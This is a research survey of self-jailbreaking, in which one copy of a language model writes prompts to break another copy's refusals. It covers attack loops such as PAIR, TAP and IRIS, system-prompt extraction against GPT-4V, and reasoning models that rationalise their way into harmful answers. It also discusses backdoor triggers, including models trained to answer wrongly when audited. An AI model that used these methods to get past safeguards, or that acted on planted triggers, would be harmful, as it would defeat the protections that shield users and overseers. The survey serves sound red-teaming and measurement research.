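# Self-jailbreaking: language models used to attack their own safeguards

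## One model as attacker and target

In self-jailbreaking, one copy of a language model writes prompts meant to get past the refusals of another copy. GPT-4 was among the early models that researchers used this way. The method is of interest partly because of the hypothesis that a model with the same weights as its target might already have information about the target that an outsider would have to discover.

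A developer trains a model to predict text, then to follow instructions, and along the way teaches it to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working malware. This is called refusal training. It is one kind of safeguard, meaning anything that stops a model from giving disallowed help, including filters outside the model that screen its inputs or outputs. Refusal training mostly leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place, so the right input, called a jailbreak, can still bring it out. Red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do.

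### The attack loop

Red-teamers at first wrote jailbreaks by hand. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that uses language models to write them, and many later attacks keep its structure. Each run starts from one harmful request. An attacker model writes a prompt, a target model replies, and a judge, which can be a model or a person, scores whether the reply contains the harmful help. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score and writes a revised prompt. This repeats until a prompt works or the run reaches its limit on attempts.

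The attack needs only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send text to the target and read its replies but can't see its internals. For each harmful request, Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate streams of up to three rounds, for at most 90 queries. Across a set of 100 requests, the attack succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, an open model of the time, on 4% against Llama 2 and on none against Claude 2.

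Those targets are long out of date, but researchers still use the loop. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a branching version of it against three recent Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of judges confirmed harmful answers on 8.5% of the requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1. In both studies, successes tended to come within the first couple of rounds. This timing is relevant to self-attack because any advantage from inside knowledge of the target should appear in the first attempts, before feedback gives all attackers much the same information.

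The same model can serve as both attacker and target in the loop. The two copies then have identical weights (the numbers set by training), but each has its own context, the text of its conversation. A model's internal state depends on both its weights and its context, so copies reading different text are in different states. The attacker cannot see the target's state or any reasoning that the interface hides, so it has to judge each prompt by the target's reply, as any outsider would. In PAIR, the attacker keeps the full history of the attack, while the target receives each prompt with no history.

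### Degrees of sameness

"The same model" can mean several things, and they are worth keeping apart.

At one extreme, a model writes a prompt and then answers it in the same conversation. The attacker and target then share more than weights, because the model can draw on its internal representations of the earlier text when it answers. This setup makes the result hard to interpret. A prompt that works with the whole discussion in context may fail in a fresh conversation, which is where a real target would receive it.

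Using the same model as attacker and target in separate conversations gives the cleaner test. The attack success rate in this setup is the self-attack rate. A low rate can mean that the target resisted well, but the attacker has also been through refusal training and may have declined to write many of the attack prompts.

One way around this is to attack with an unlocked model, whose refusals have been removed by further training, such as Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral. A developer can also use a helpful-only model, an internal version not trained to refuse. Either will carry out the attack, but its weights differ slightly from the target's, and that difference affects refusals, the behaviour under attack.

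Sibling models are a more distant case. They belong to the same family and share a developer and probably much of their data and training methods. How similarly they respond to attack has to be tested. Franco found that a one-shot persuasion method succeeded on 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and on 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco had switched to a newer attacker between the two rounds, which may explain some of the gap, but the results still give little reason to assume that findings about one model will hold for the next in its family.

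In the last case, the attacker and target are unrelated models. Franco's attackers were from the Qwen family, made by a different company from the targets. Franco chose unlocked models so that refusals by the attacker would not distort the measurement.

The self-attack advantage is the extra success a model has in attacking itself, compared with another attacker that is equally capable, equally compliant and given the same feedback. Raw comparisons rarely isolate it. When Chao and colleagues tested three attackers on Vicuna, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. But Mixtral was much larger than Vicuna, and Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did badly because of its stronger refusal training and its trouble keeping to the required output format. The attackers differed in so many ways that the ranking is very weak evidence about the effect of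 shared weights.

### How tries and judges change the rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer within a stated number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, since the rate normally counts goals reached, not attacks that worked. Franco instead divides by the number of attempts. When six fixed disguises were applied to every request, Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers in 46,956 attempts, a rate of 0.17%. Counted by request, the rate could be as high as 1%.

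Studies often also report a query count, the number of prompts sent to the target. Chao and colleagues averaged it over successful attacks only, which can make a resistant model look easy to break. They reported an average of 13.7 queries per success for an early Claude model, but their attack succeeded on only 3% of requests.

In a best-of-N attack, the attacker makes N tries and needs only one to succeed. Hughes and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and showed that success rises steadily with the number of samples. If each try works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

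An invented example shows how this affects a reported rate. Suppose a test has 100 requests, and the target gives a harmful answer half the time on 10 of them, 2% of the time on another 40, and never on the remaining 50. For every request, a further 3% of replies are empty, meaning the model doesn't refuse but says nothing useful. A strict judge counts only the harmful answers, while a lenient judge also counts the empty replies.

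| Tries per request | ASR, strict judge | ASR, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 17.3% | 39.2% |
| 100 | 44.7% | 97.4% |

The attacker and the target are the same in every cell. The choice of judge hardly matters with one try, but with a hundred, the target resists more than half the requests under one judge and seems to have no safeguards at all under another, because each extra try gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

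Real comparisons have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a 2023 study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% was a best of 392 samples, while the 31% came from a single sample. They also sent a set of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge.

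The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that simple random variation of the prompt did worse than a purpose-trained attacker on a single try against GPT-4.1-mini, but better by the fifteenth. They attribute this to differences in how easily requests succeed. They model the spread of *p*, the chance of success on a single try, across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and derive that the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks roughly as N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a success chance close to zero, so this share shrinks slowly. Using 100 tries per request, they could predict the success rate at 1,000 tries to within two percentage points on average. The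 reliability of such curves is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success does not follow a clean power law in N, and that an apparent change of regime at large N may come from the limited size of the test sets.

This spread also appears in deployed systems. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads. In one setting, with the extra safeguards off, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one try and 78.6% after 200. If every test case had carried the same 17.8% chance per try, attacks would have succeeded in nearly all of them within 30 tries, so some cases were evidently easier to attack than others.

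### Empty answers and unreliable judges

The lenient judge in the example is no caricature. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Many judges of that period asked only whether the model had refused. Souly and colleagues built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, from 313 harmful requests with checkable answers and a scorer that also asks whether the answer is any good:

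score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1, so a refusal and a useless answer both score zero. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, a judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT scorer was off by 0.01.

They also found a reason for the empty answers. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, which answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any change in score had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. An attack can therefore get past a refusal without producing a useful answer.

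Automated judges still disagree about which answers are harmful, even after StrongREJECT. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave the same 596 answers to four judges and compared their labels with human ones. A purpose-built classifier identified 97% of the harmful answers, while three small general-purpose models identified between 6% and 65%. Gao's figures imply that a success rate of about 45% by human labels would be 53% by the classifier's labels and 3% by those of the weakest judge. Franco's five judges, all frontier models from different vendors, labeled between 20% and 67% of the same answers harmful, which is why Franco required four votes out of five.

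In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers obtained under attack and found that four common automated judges performed only slightly better than chance. The test was harder than judging all answers, because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. But attack success rates are calculated by counting flagged answers, so errors on these answers still matter. In one of their comparisons, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest once they corrected for the judge's false alarms.

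### Self-jailbreaking without an attacker

Since October 2025, "self-jailbreaking" has also had a meaning that involves no attack. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) uses the term for cases where a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, reasons its way out of refusing. A user plainly asks for something harmful. The model notes in its reasoning that the request is harmful, then assumes an innocent purpose the user never mentioned, and answers.

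Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight reasoning models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, including three sizes of s1.1, two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and models from Microsoft and Nvidia. Their makers had taken existing models and trained them further on harmless material, mostly mathematics, science or code. Yong and Bach gave the models the StrongREJECT requests with no jailbreak added. GPT-5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 and searched the reasoning for self-jailbreaking sentences. In a check against 250 hand-labelled transcripts, 94% of the transcripts GPT-5 flagged contained such sentences, and it missed 7% of the transcripts that contained them.

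The underlying models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. After reasoning training, the rate was between 60% and 95%. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it accounts for part of the increase but leaves much of it unexplained. Any score above 1 from the judge counted as harmful, although a 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one real detail. This low threshold inflates the absolute rates, but it does not explain the increase if the same threshold applied before and after training.

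The models could still recognise harm, classifying 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly. To test whether the rationalising sentences had any effect, Yong and Bach took 102 cases from the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 and regenerated each of these sentences until it no longer rationalised. The original sentences shifted the model's internal activity towards compliance and away from a signal of harmfulness, while the replacements had little effect on either.

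Adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the s1.1 model's training data cut its rate of unsafe answers from 80.2% to 4.9%. About 37% of its safe answers still contained a self-jailbreaking passage, but the model now overrode it. The retrained model did less well against a collection of deliberate jailbreaks, giving unsafe answers 19.7% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the original.

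Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, arrived at nearly the same term in the same month, but they attribute a much larger share of unsafe answers to the behaviour, nearly 80% of those they analysed and 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The two sets of figures do not really conflict, because Mao and colleagues' test set includes adversarial prompts, so some of their cases did have an attacker. They also count answers where the model's reasoning identified the harm but treated a warning as enough, and these make up more than half of their cases.

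The two senses of "self-jailbreaking" overlap in one experiment. Yong and Bach took self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1's reasoning and tried them as jailbreaks on other models. The sentences worked on the refusal-trained model that s1.1 descends from and on models from other families.

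## Why shared weights might or might not help

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, had a model attack itself partly because they believed it would understand its own safety training better than another model's, but they did not test this. The belief is right only if three conditions hold, with weaker evidence for each than for the one before: the model's weights determine when it refuses, the model can use that information when asked, and it can turn the information into a prompt that works.

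### How far the weights determine refusals

An attacker that is a copy of its target has the same mechanism for refusing, because the two models share weights. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a 2024 result from Arditi and colleagues, who showed that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses. A direction is a pattern in the numbers the model computes from its weights and the text it reads. Removing this pattern was enough to get past refusals, and adding it was enough to cause them.

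However, a model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. Wu and colleagues also asked LLaVA-1.5, an open model, to name people in photographs. One version gave a name 67% of the time with its default system prompt, but only 8% of the time with a system prompt written for safety. An attacker that can't see the system prompt therefore lacks much of what determines the target's behaviour.

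Whether a model refuses a prompt also depends partly on chance. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), several models received the same prompts repeatedly with different random seeds. Even with the randomness setting at zero, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal on some runs and an answer on others. At a setting of 1, the range was 12% to 24%. Errors in judging the responses account for some of these flips. Still, for prompts like these, a model could at best predict its probability of refusing.

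Models also represent refusal separately from the judgement that a request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that they represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's instruction and refusal just after it, and that the two can differ. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place. So a model that tried to predict whether a prompt would be refused by judging how harmful it looked would be using the wrong signal.

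### Whether a model can use the information

Models are fairly good at predicting their own refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested four models, which were right 80% to 96% of the time overall. They were right only 56% to 79% of the time on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which matter most to an attacker. Gondil did not test how well other models could make these predictions, so the scores may reflect general knowledge of what chatbots refuse.

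*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model has privileged access to a fact about itself only if it can get the fact more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns that they have a fever by reading a thermometer is not introspecting, because anyone else could have read it too.

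### Predicting a response and constructing a prompt

Even a model that could predict its refusals perfectly would still have to write a prompt that avoids one. Prediction goes from a prompt *x* to the response *f*(*x*), the same direction in which a neural network computes, but the attack requires finding an *x* that produces a desired response *y*. Having the weights gives no direct way to run the computation backwards, so the model has to search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

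The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has given the extreme example of a model that behaves badly only when its prompt contains the factors of a certain 617-digit number. The rule is easy to understand and the model can apply it, but nobody can write the prompt without factoring the number, which is beyond current methods. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) formalizes a version of this. A malicious trainer can alter a classifier so that anyone with a secret key can modify any input to get a chosen output. Someone without the key who can only query the classifier cannot feasibly find even one input on which its output differs from the original's.

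Ordinary refusals aren't locked like this. Many different prompts may get past them, and a near miss can show an attacker what to change. But a jailbreak has to change the target's response without changing what is being requested. If the attacker makes the request harmless, the target will answer, but the answer won't be useful to the attacker.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested a close analogue outside safety. They gave seven models a few facts about a person or a house and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the house cost more than $1.5 million. Then they asked each model to edit the facts so that its own prediction would flip, and checked the edit in a fresh conversation. Each of the three datasets had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could query a model on all of them and see exactly where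 its answers changed.

The models' edits usually worked, but they were far too large. OpenAI's o3 flipped its answer every time, but it overshot the nearest point that would have flipped it by 16% to 50% of the data's full range, depending on the dataset. For house prices, it often returned the biggest house available. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models' edits were often too small. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, the models found a smallest working edit about 15% of the time.

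An attacker could fail in either of these ways. It could change a harmful request so much that the target answers because the request is no longer harmful, or so little that the target still refuses.

Mayne and colleagues mostly ruled out unstable boundaries and trouble measuring edits as explanations for the failures. One model's boundary was stable enough that 91% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. The reasoning models could measure the size of an edit almost perfectly. But in 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, they found that the model never tried to predict its own answer. It wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another system. Instructing it to predict itself step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) had already found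 that models' accounts of what would change their answers often disagreed with their actual answers.

These models are old, and a newer one might do better. However, Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task, so there is little reason to assume that greater capability alone would fix the problem.

### *Eliciting bad contexts*

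In January 2025, Geoffrey Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute posed a related problem in a post, *Eliciting bad contexts*. Suppose an AI agent behaves well in one context but in some sense knows of another in which it would behave badly, such as by inserting a security hole into code. Can anyone get the agent to produce that context?

The problem looks tractable because anyone can check a proposed context by running the model on it and reading the output. Irving, Bloom and Korbak thought this might make it easier than the general problem of extracting what a model knows, where there may be no way to confirm the answer. But they knew of no method that worked, and they expected a solution to need access to the model's internals.

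They also considered that a model might know some bad context exists but be unable to write it out in full. They thought this was not most of the problem in practice, and that solving only the cases where it does not arise would remove a lot of risk. A commenter on the post doubted that models even know such contexts exist. On this view, a model has no list of situations in which it would misbehave, because it works out what to do only when it meets one.

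Irving, Bloom and Korbak wanted to find contexts in which a model goes wrong of its own accord. They treated jailbreaks as a complication, because an attacker who searches hard enough may always find some input that produces a bad output. In self-jailbreaking, finding such an input counts as success. That should make the task easier, but both problems require getting from something in the weights to a string of text.

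Two later studies tested that step with backdoors, which are triggers deliberately trained into a model. In *ContextBench* (2025), Graham, Stevinson, Bloom and colleagues tried to recover triggers by searching with full access to the weights. Their search swaps one token at a time, using the model's internals to pick promising swaps. In models trained to give wrong answers when a password appeared, it found one-token passwords in 5.1% of cases and never found passwords of two or three tokens. They attribute this to the lack of any sign of progress until the whole password is in place.

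Another of their models gave wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. The same search also failed on this model at first. It succeeded in nearly 100% of cases once the researchers gave it an internal signal to aim for, which they had learned from examples of the trigger. The information was in the weights, but extracting it required prior knowledge of the trigger.

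In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted triggers in two small open models, asked each model to guess its own trigger, and scored the overlap with the true trigger from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0. One likely cause is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't say what leads to B. Adding reversed examples to the training data raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.04, even when counting the best of 200 guesses. Earlier work had more success with reversed examples, but on larger models and simpler triggers.

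Trial and error did work. Shen and colleagues had the model propose a trigger, tried it on ten prompts given to a frozen copy of the model, and rewarded the model according to how often the trigger worked. After this training, the scores on five kinds of backdoor were between 0.54 and 1. The model improved by using information from queries to the copy, which an outsider could also have made. It is still unknown whether a different model would have learned as fast from the same rewards.

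These results probably exaggerate how hard it is for a model to attack itself, because jailbreaks are many and varied, unlike planted triggers, which are arbitrary and rare. But they do show that a model may be unable to write down information stored in its weights.

### Other reasons for a high self-attack rate

A model may succeed against itself simply because it is good at writing persuasive prompts, in which case it would do well against other targets too. In Chao and colleagues' test, Mixtral did better against Vicuna than Vicuna did against itself, so other differences between the two attackers outweighed any benefit of shared weights.

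Feedback is another explanation. Wu and colleagues report that their self-attack produced a working prompt 12% of the time in one round and 27% in two, though elsewhere they give 39% for two. They attribute the improvement to the target's replies. But two independent tries at 12% each would succeed about 23% of the time without feedback, so if the 27% figure is right, most of the gain could come from trying twice. In either case, a different attacker could have had the same second try and the same replies.

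Style is the explanation hardest to tell apart from self-knowledge. A model's prompts may work well on its copies because they resemble text the model would write itself. The evidence for this comes mostly from models used as judges. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, even though the judges were not told who had written each answer. Telling them slightly reduced the effect. The judges seemed to favour text like their own, whether or not they recognised it.

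Not all models show this preference. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings with those of trained human raters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two earlier Claude models barely did, and the small Llama 3 8B underrated its own. A model that favours a text when grading it also won't necessarily obey it. The two may be connected, though, since *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models rely more on style than on formal labels to identify who is speaking.

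If style explains a self-attack advantage, shared weights help even if the attacker has no information about the target. Another model could get the same benefit by imitating the target's writing.

### What queries can replace

Mayne and colleagues, as outsiders, queried each model on every input and learned where its answers changed far more accurately than the model could report. Nobody can query a model on every possible prompt, but an outsider with unlimited queries can keep testing draft prompts until one works. Self-knowledge would then only save the attacker some queries.

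An invented example shows how many queries prediction might save. Suppose 2% of the prompts an attacker drafts would work. If it sends every draft, it needs 50 queries per success on average. Now suppose it predicts whether each draft will work and sends only the promising ones. Suppose also that its predictions are right 75% of the time for good and bad drafts alike, roughly what Gondil's better models managed on borderline requests. Then 5.8% of the drafts it sends will work, so it needs about 17 queries per success. It also has to write about 67 drafts per success instead of 50, because it discards some that would have worked.

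Each prediction requires running the attacker, which takes about as much computing as running the target. An outsider who uses the same computing to query the target gets its actual response, which is more reliable than any prediction of it. So while queries are freely available, these predictions would not count as privileged access by Song and colleagues' standard. Predictions do save queries, which matters when queries are scarce, for instance because the provider bans accounts that send suspicious prompts.

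An attacker that shares the target's weights also inherits its refusals, and those weights give it no information about safeguards outside the model. A safety classifier that screens prompts or answers is usually a separate model. Shen and colleagues built such a guard using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to check incoming prompts for suspected triggers. It was right 95.6% of the time on average. A copy of the protected model might have information about the triggers, but it couldn't learn from its own weights which prompts the guard would miss.

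A prompt has to get past both the model and the classifier. Suppose the classifier stops 95% of the prompts that would otherwise work. If self-knowledge raised the success rate against the model alone from 40% to 60%, the rate against the whole system would rise only from 2% to 3%.

### Measuring the self-attack advantage

To separate these explanations, researchers can have several models attack one another and themselves. For an attacker *a* and a target *t*, a simple model of the results is

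logit(ASR of *a* on *t*) = attacker strength of *a* + target weakness of *t* + *g* if *a* = *t*

where *g* is the self-attack advantage. The logit of a rate *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. Odds are a better scale than percentage points because a rise from 89% to 99% removes nearly all the remaining failures, while a rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of them. At exactly 0% or 100% the logit is infinite, so the test needs targets that the attackers break some of the time.

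Take two invented models, A and B, with these success rates:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 60% | 50% |
| Attacker B | 40% | 31% |

Model A beats B by the same large margin in log-odds whether the target is A or B, so A is the better attacker and *g* is zero. If B's success rate against itself were 50%, *g* would be about 0.4, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. This calculation has to assume that *g* is the same for both models, because estimating a separate *g* for each requires at least three models.

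That flexibility is probably necessary, based on similar work on models as judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) allowed the effect of a judge scoring its own output to vary across ten judges. The effect varied so much that the average was no longer statistically significant.

The closest existing analogue to the formula is Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, which predicts a judge's score from the human rating, the judge's general leniency, a term for the judge's own answers and another for answers from the same family. The human rating controls for the possibility that a model's answers really are better than its rivals'. In the attack formula, the results against other targets are the corresponding control. A family term would be useful here too, because if models from the same family share some of the advantage, counting them as outsiders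 underestimates *g*.

A positive *g* means self-knowledge only if every attacker has the same requests, number of tries, judge and target settings, including the system prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on another model. If the self-attacker gets replies from its target while the other attackers develop their attacks on another model, *g* will include the value of that feedback. The judge should not be a model under test or a relative of one, since it may favour its own writing.

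Willingness to attack is harder to equalise. The strength term accounts for a general reluctance to write attacks, but not for a specific reluctance to attack a copy of oneself. Withholding the target's identity would remove that problem, but an attacker that doesn't know it is attacking a copy has no reason to use what it knows about itself. Researchers could run the test both with and without telling the attacker what the target is. They could also have a third model rewrite every prompt in its own words before the target sees it, which should remove most of any benefit from style. If an advantage appeared on the first try, grew when the attacker knew the target was a copy, and remained after the rewriting, it would be hard to explain without self-knowledge.

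## Early demonstrations on GPT-4V and GPT-4

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 reported success rates above 90% for attacks in which a GPT-4 model helped to break its own safeguards. Neither study tested a different attacker in the same role, so neither could measure whether a model has an advantage in attacking itself. Both teams ran ablations, removing one part of the method and measuring again, and the results suggest that much of the success depended little on the model's knowledge of itself.

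### Naming people in photographs

Wu and colleagues ran their experiments in October 2023 on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI had trained it to refuse to name real people in photographs. The attack started from GPT-4V's system prompt, which OpenAI kept confidential but the researchers had extracted. The attacker looked for weaknesses in this text and rewrote it as a jailbreak. If GPT-4V refused, the attacker received the refusal and tried once more. Finally, people edited the prompts by hand.

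Wu and colleagues call the attacker GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4V in others, so it may have been a model closely related to the target rather than the same model.

They tested the prompts on 100 photographs of celebrities and counted a success whenever GPT-4V gave a real person's name, even the wrong one. Plain requests and a simple standard attack never got a name. The other results depended heavily on the language:

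| Language | Prompts as the model wrote them | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 99% |
| Chinese | 5% | 82% |
| Thai | 0% | 54% |

Most of the names given in English were correct. The right name appeared in 52% of all English attempts with the model's own prompts and in 95% with the edited prompts.

The 99% includes the effect of human edits, so it is not a self-attack rate. In Thai, nearly all of the success depended on those edits. The edited prompts show that GPT-4V was vulnerable in all three languages, but the model's own prompts worked almost only in English. If the model had understood its safety training well, it might have found some of the weaknesses in Chinese and Thai too. But it may have written worse prompts in those languages, or the prompts may have become less effective in translation, if the researchers translated them from English.

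The 59% probably leaves out runs that never produced a usable prompt. Wu and colleagues measured how often the attacker produced one on a related task, where a prompt worked if it got GPT-4V to infer something sensitive about a person, such as their religion. They give two conflicting figures for two rounds, 27% and 39%, which both seem to be for this task.

Those two figures differ by 12 percentage points, which matches the 12% of runs that succeeded in the first round, so perhaps 27% of runs succeeded in the second round and 39% in either round. In that case, 31% of the runs that reached the second round succeeded, and the target's replies probably helped a lot.

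On that reading, a complete run would get a name from a given photograph about 23% of the time (0.39 × 0.59) if naming people was about as hard as the related task.

Wu and colleagues also ran the attack without giving the attacker the system prompt, and it produced no working prompts within two rounds. The attacker's weights had not changed, so whatever they encoded about its safety training was not enough by itself. It lacked the system prompt, which the researchers could have given to any model.

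This ablation is weak evidence. The attack works by rewriting the system prompt, so withholding the prompt removed the text to be rewritten as well as the information in it. Zero successes also mean little if there were only a few runs. At a success rate of 27%, five runs would all fail about a fifth of the time. The ablation is still the study's closest test of its premise about self-understanding. A proper test would have given the same system prompt to another capable model and compared the results.

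### How IRIS works

*GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) describes IRIS, a method that needs neither the system prompt nor human editing. It uses one model as both attacker and target.

IRIS first sends the harmful request as written. If the target refuses, the model receives the refusal, explains it, and revises the prompt for the next attempt. The loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if the target replies with at least 20 words, which IRIS treats as a sign that the target has not refused.

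A long reply can still be harmless, so IRIS adds a final step. The target receives its own reply, rates how harmful it is, and writes a more harmful version. Ramesh and colleagues report a limit of 13 queries per run, three for each of the four rounds and one for the final step.

Because the first round uses the original request, at most three revisions reach the target. A run that succeeds on the second attempt takes five queries, and one that succeeds on the third takes eight. The averages were 5.3 queries for GPT-4 Turbo and 6.7 for GPT-4, so one or two revisions were usually enough. An attacker with inside knowledge would likely succeed early, but so would a good writer attacking a weak target.

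Ramesh and colleagues tested IRIS on 50 harmful requests in April 2024. A human annotator judged the answers. IRIS succeeded on 98% of the requests with GPT-4 and 92% with GPT-4 Turbo. With two independent runs per request, the rates were 100% and 98%. On a second set of 100 requests, IRIS succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 Turbo and 95% with the newer GPT-4o.

The results for Meta's open Llama models varied much more:

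| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18% |
| Llama-3-70B | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% |

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the stronger models' greater ability to follow the method's instructions. This is plausible, but the same model is both attacker and target in a self-attack, so a stronger model might write better prompts or carry out the final step more readily. Size alone can't explain the pattern, since the 8-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 18% to 62% between one release and the next.

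### The comparison with PAIR and TAP

Ramesh and colleagues compared IRIS with PAIR and TAP, two attacks that use a separate attacker. Chao and colleagues introduced the PAIR loop, and Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) in *Tree of Attacks* (2023).

TAP adds branching and pruning to PAIR. In each round, the attacker writes four revisions of every remaining prompt. A judge discards revisions that no longer match the original request, and the target answers the rest. If no answer fully succeeds, the judge keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round. The attack runs for at most ten rounds.

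Ramesh and colleagues did not run either rival themselves. They took the figures from Mehrotra and colleagues, who had used Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as the attacker in both. One of the figures does not belong in the comparison. They describe all the success rates as human judgements, but the 44% they give for PAIR against GPT-4 Turbo is the rate according to a GPT-4 judge. The human-judged rate was 58%. With that corrected, the results are:

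| Attack | Attacker | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 60% | 58% |
| TAP | Vicuna-13B | 74% | 76% |
| IRIS, revision only, two runs | the target model | 68% | 54% |
| IRIS, one run | the target model | 98% | 92% |
| IRIS, two runs | the target model | 100% | 98% |

The full IRIS method easily beats PAIR and TAP, but the attacks differ in many ways besides whether the attacker shares the target's weights. GPT-4 was far more capable than Vicuna-13B and would probably have written better prompts against any target. IRIS also has a final step that PAIR and TAP lack.

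The test conditions also differed. Mehrotra and colleagues attacked a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, while Ramesh and colleagues attacked one from April 2024. Both studies used the same version of GPT-4, so the GPT-4 column is the fairer comparison. But Mehrotra and colleagues cut off the target's replies at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so their human judges had less text in which to find harmful material.

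The search procedure alone can change the success rate by as much as the gap between IRIS and TAP. Mehrotra and colleagues tested versions of TAP with the same attacker against GPT-4 Turbo, using GPT-4 to score success. Removing branching lowered the success rate from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the unbranched search 40 times per request to compensate. Removing pruning lowered it to 72% and more than doubled the number of queries.

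TAP depends even more on its judge. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in that role, the success rate fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge kept labeling attempts as successful too early, which ended the search.

PAIR and TAP both usually used GPT-4 as the judge. When GPT-4 was also the target, it scored the attempts to jailbreak it, and in TAP it also chose which prompts to keep. Comparing these attacks with IRIS therefore does not cleanly isolate the effect of help from the target model.

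Vicuna-13B was both the attacker and one of the targets in the same tests, so they also include a self-attack, which Mehrotra and colleagues did not single out. By human judgement, Vicuna jailbroke itself on 82% of requests with PAIR and 84% with TAP. PAIR did better against Vicuna than against any other target, but Vicuna had little refusal training, and the tests used no other attacker.

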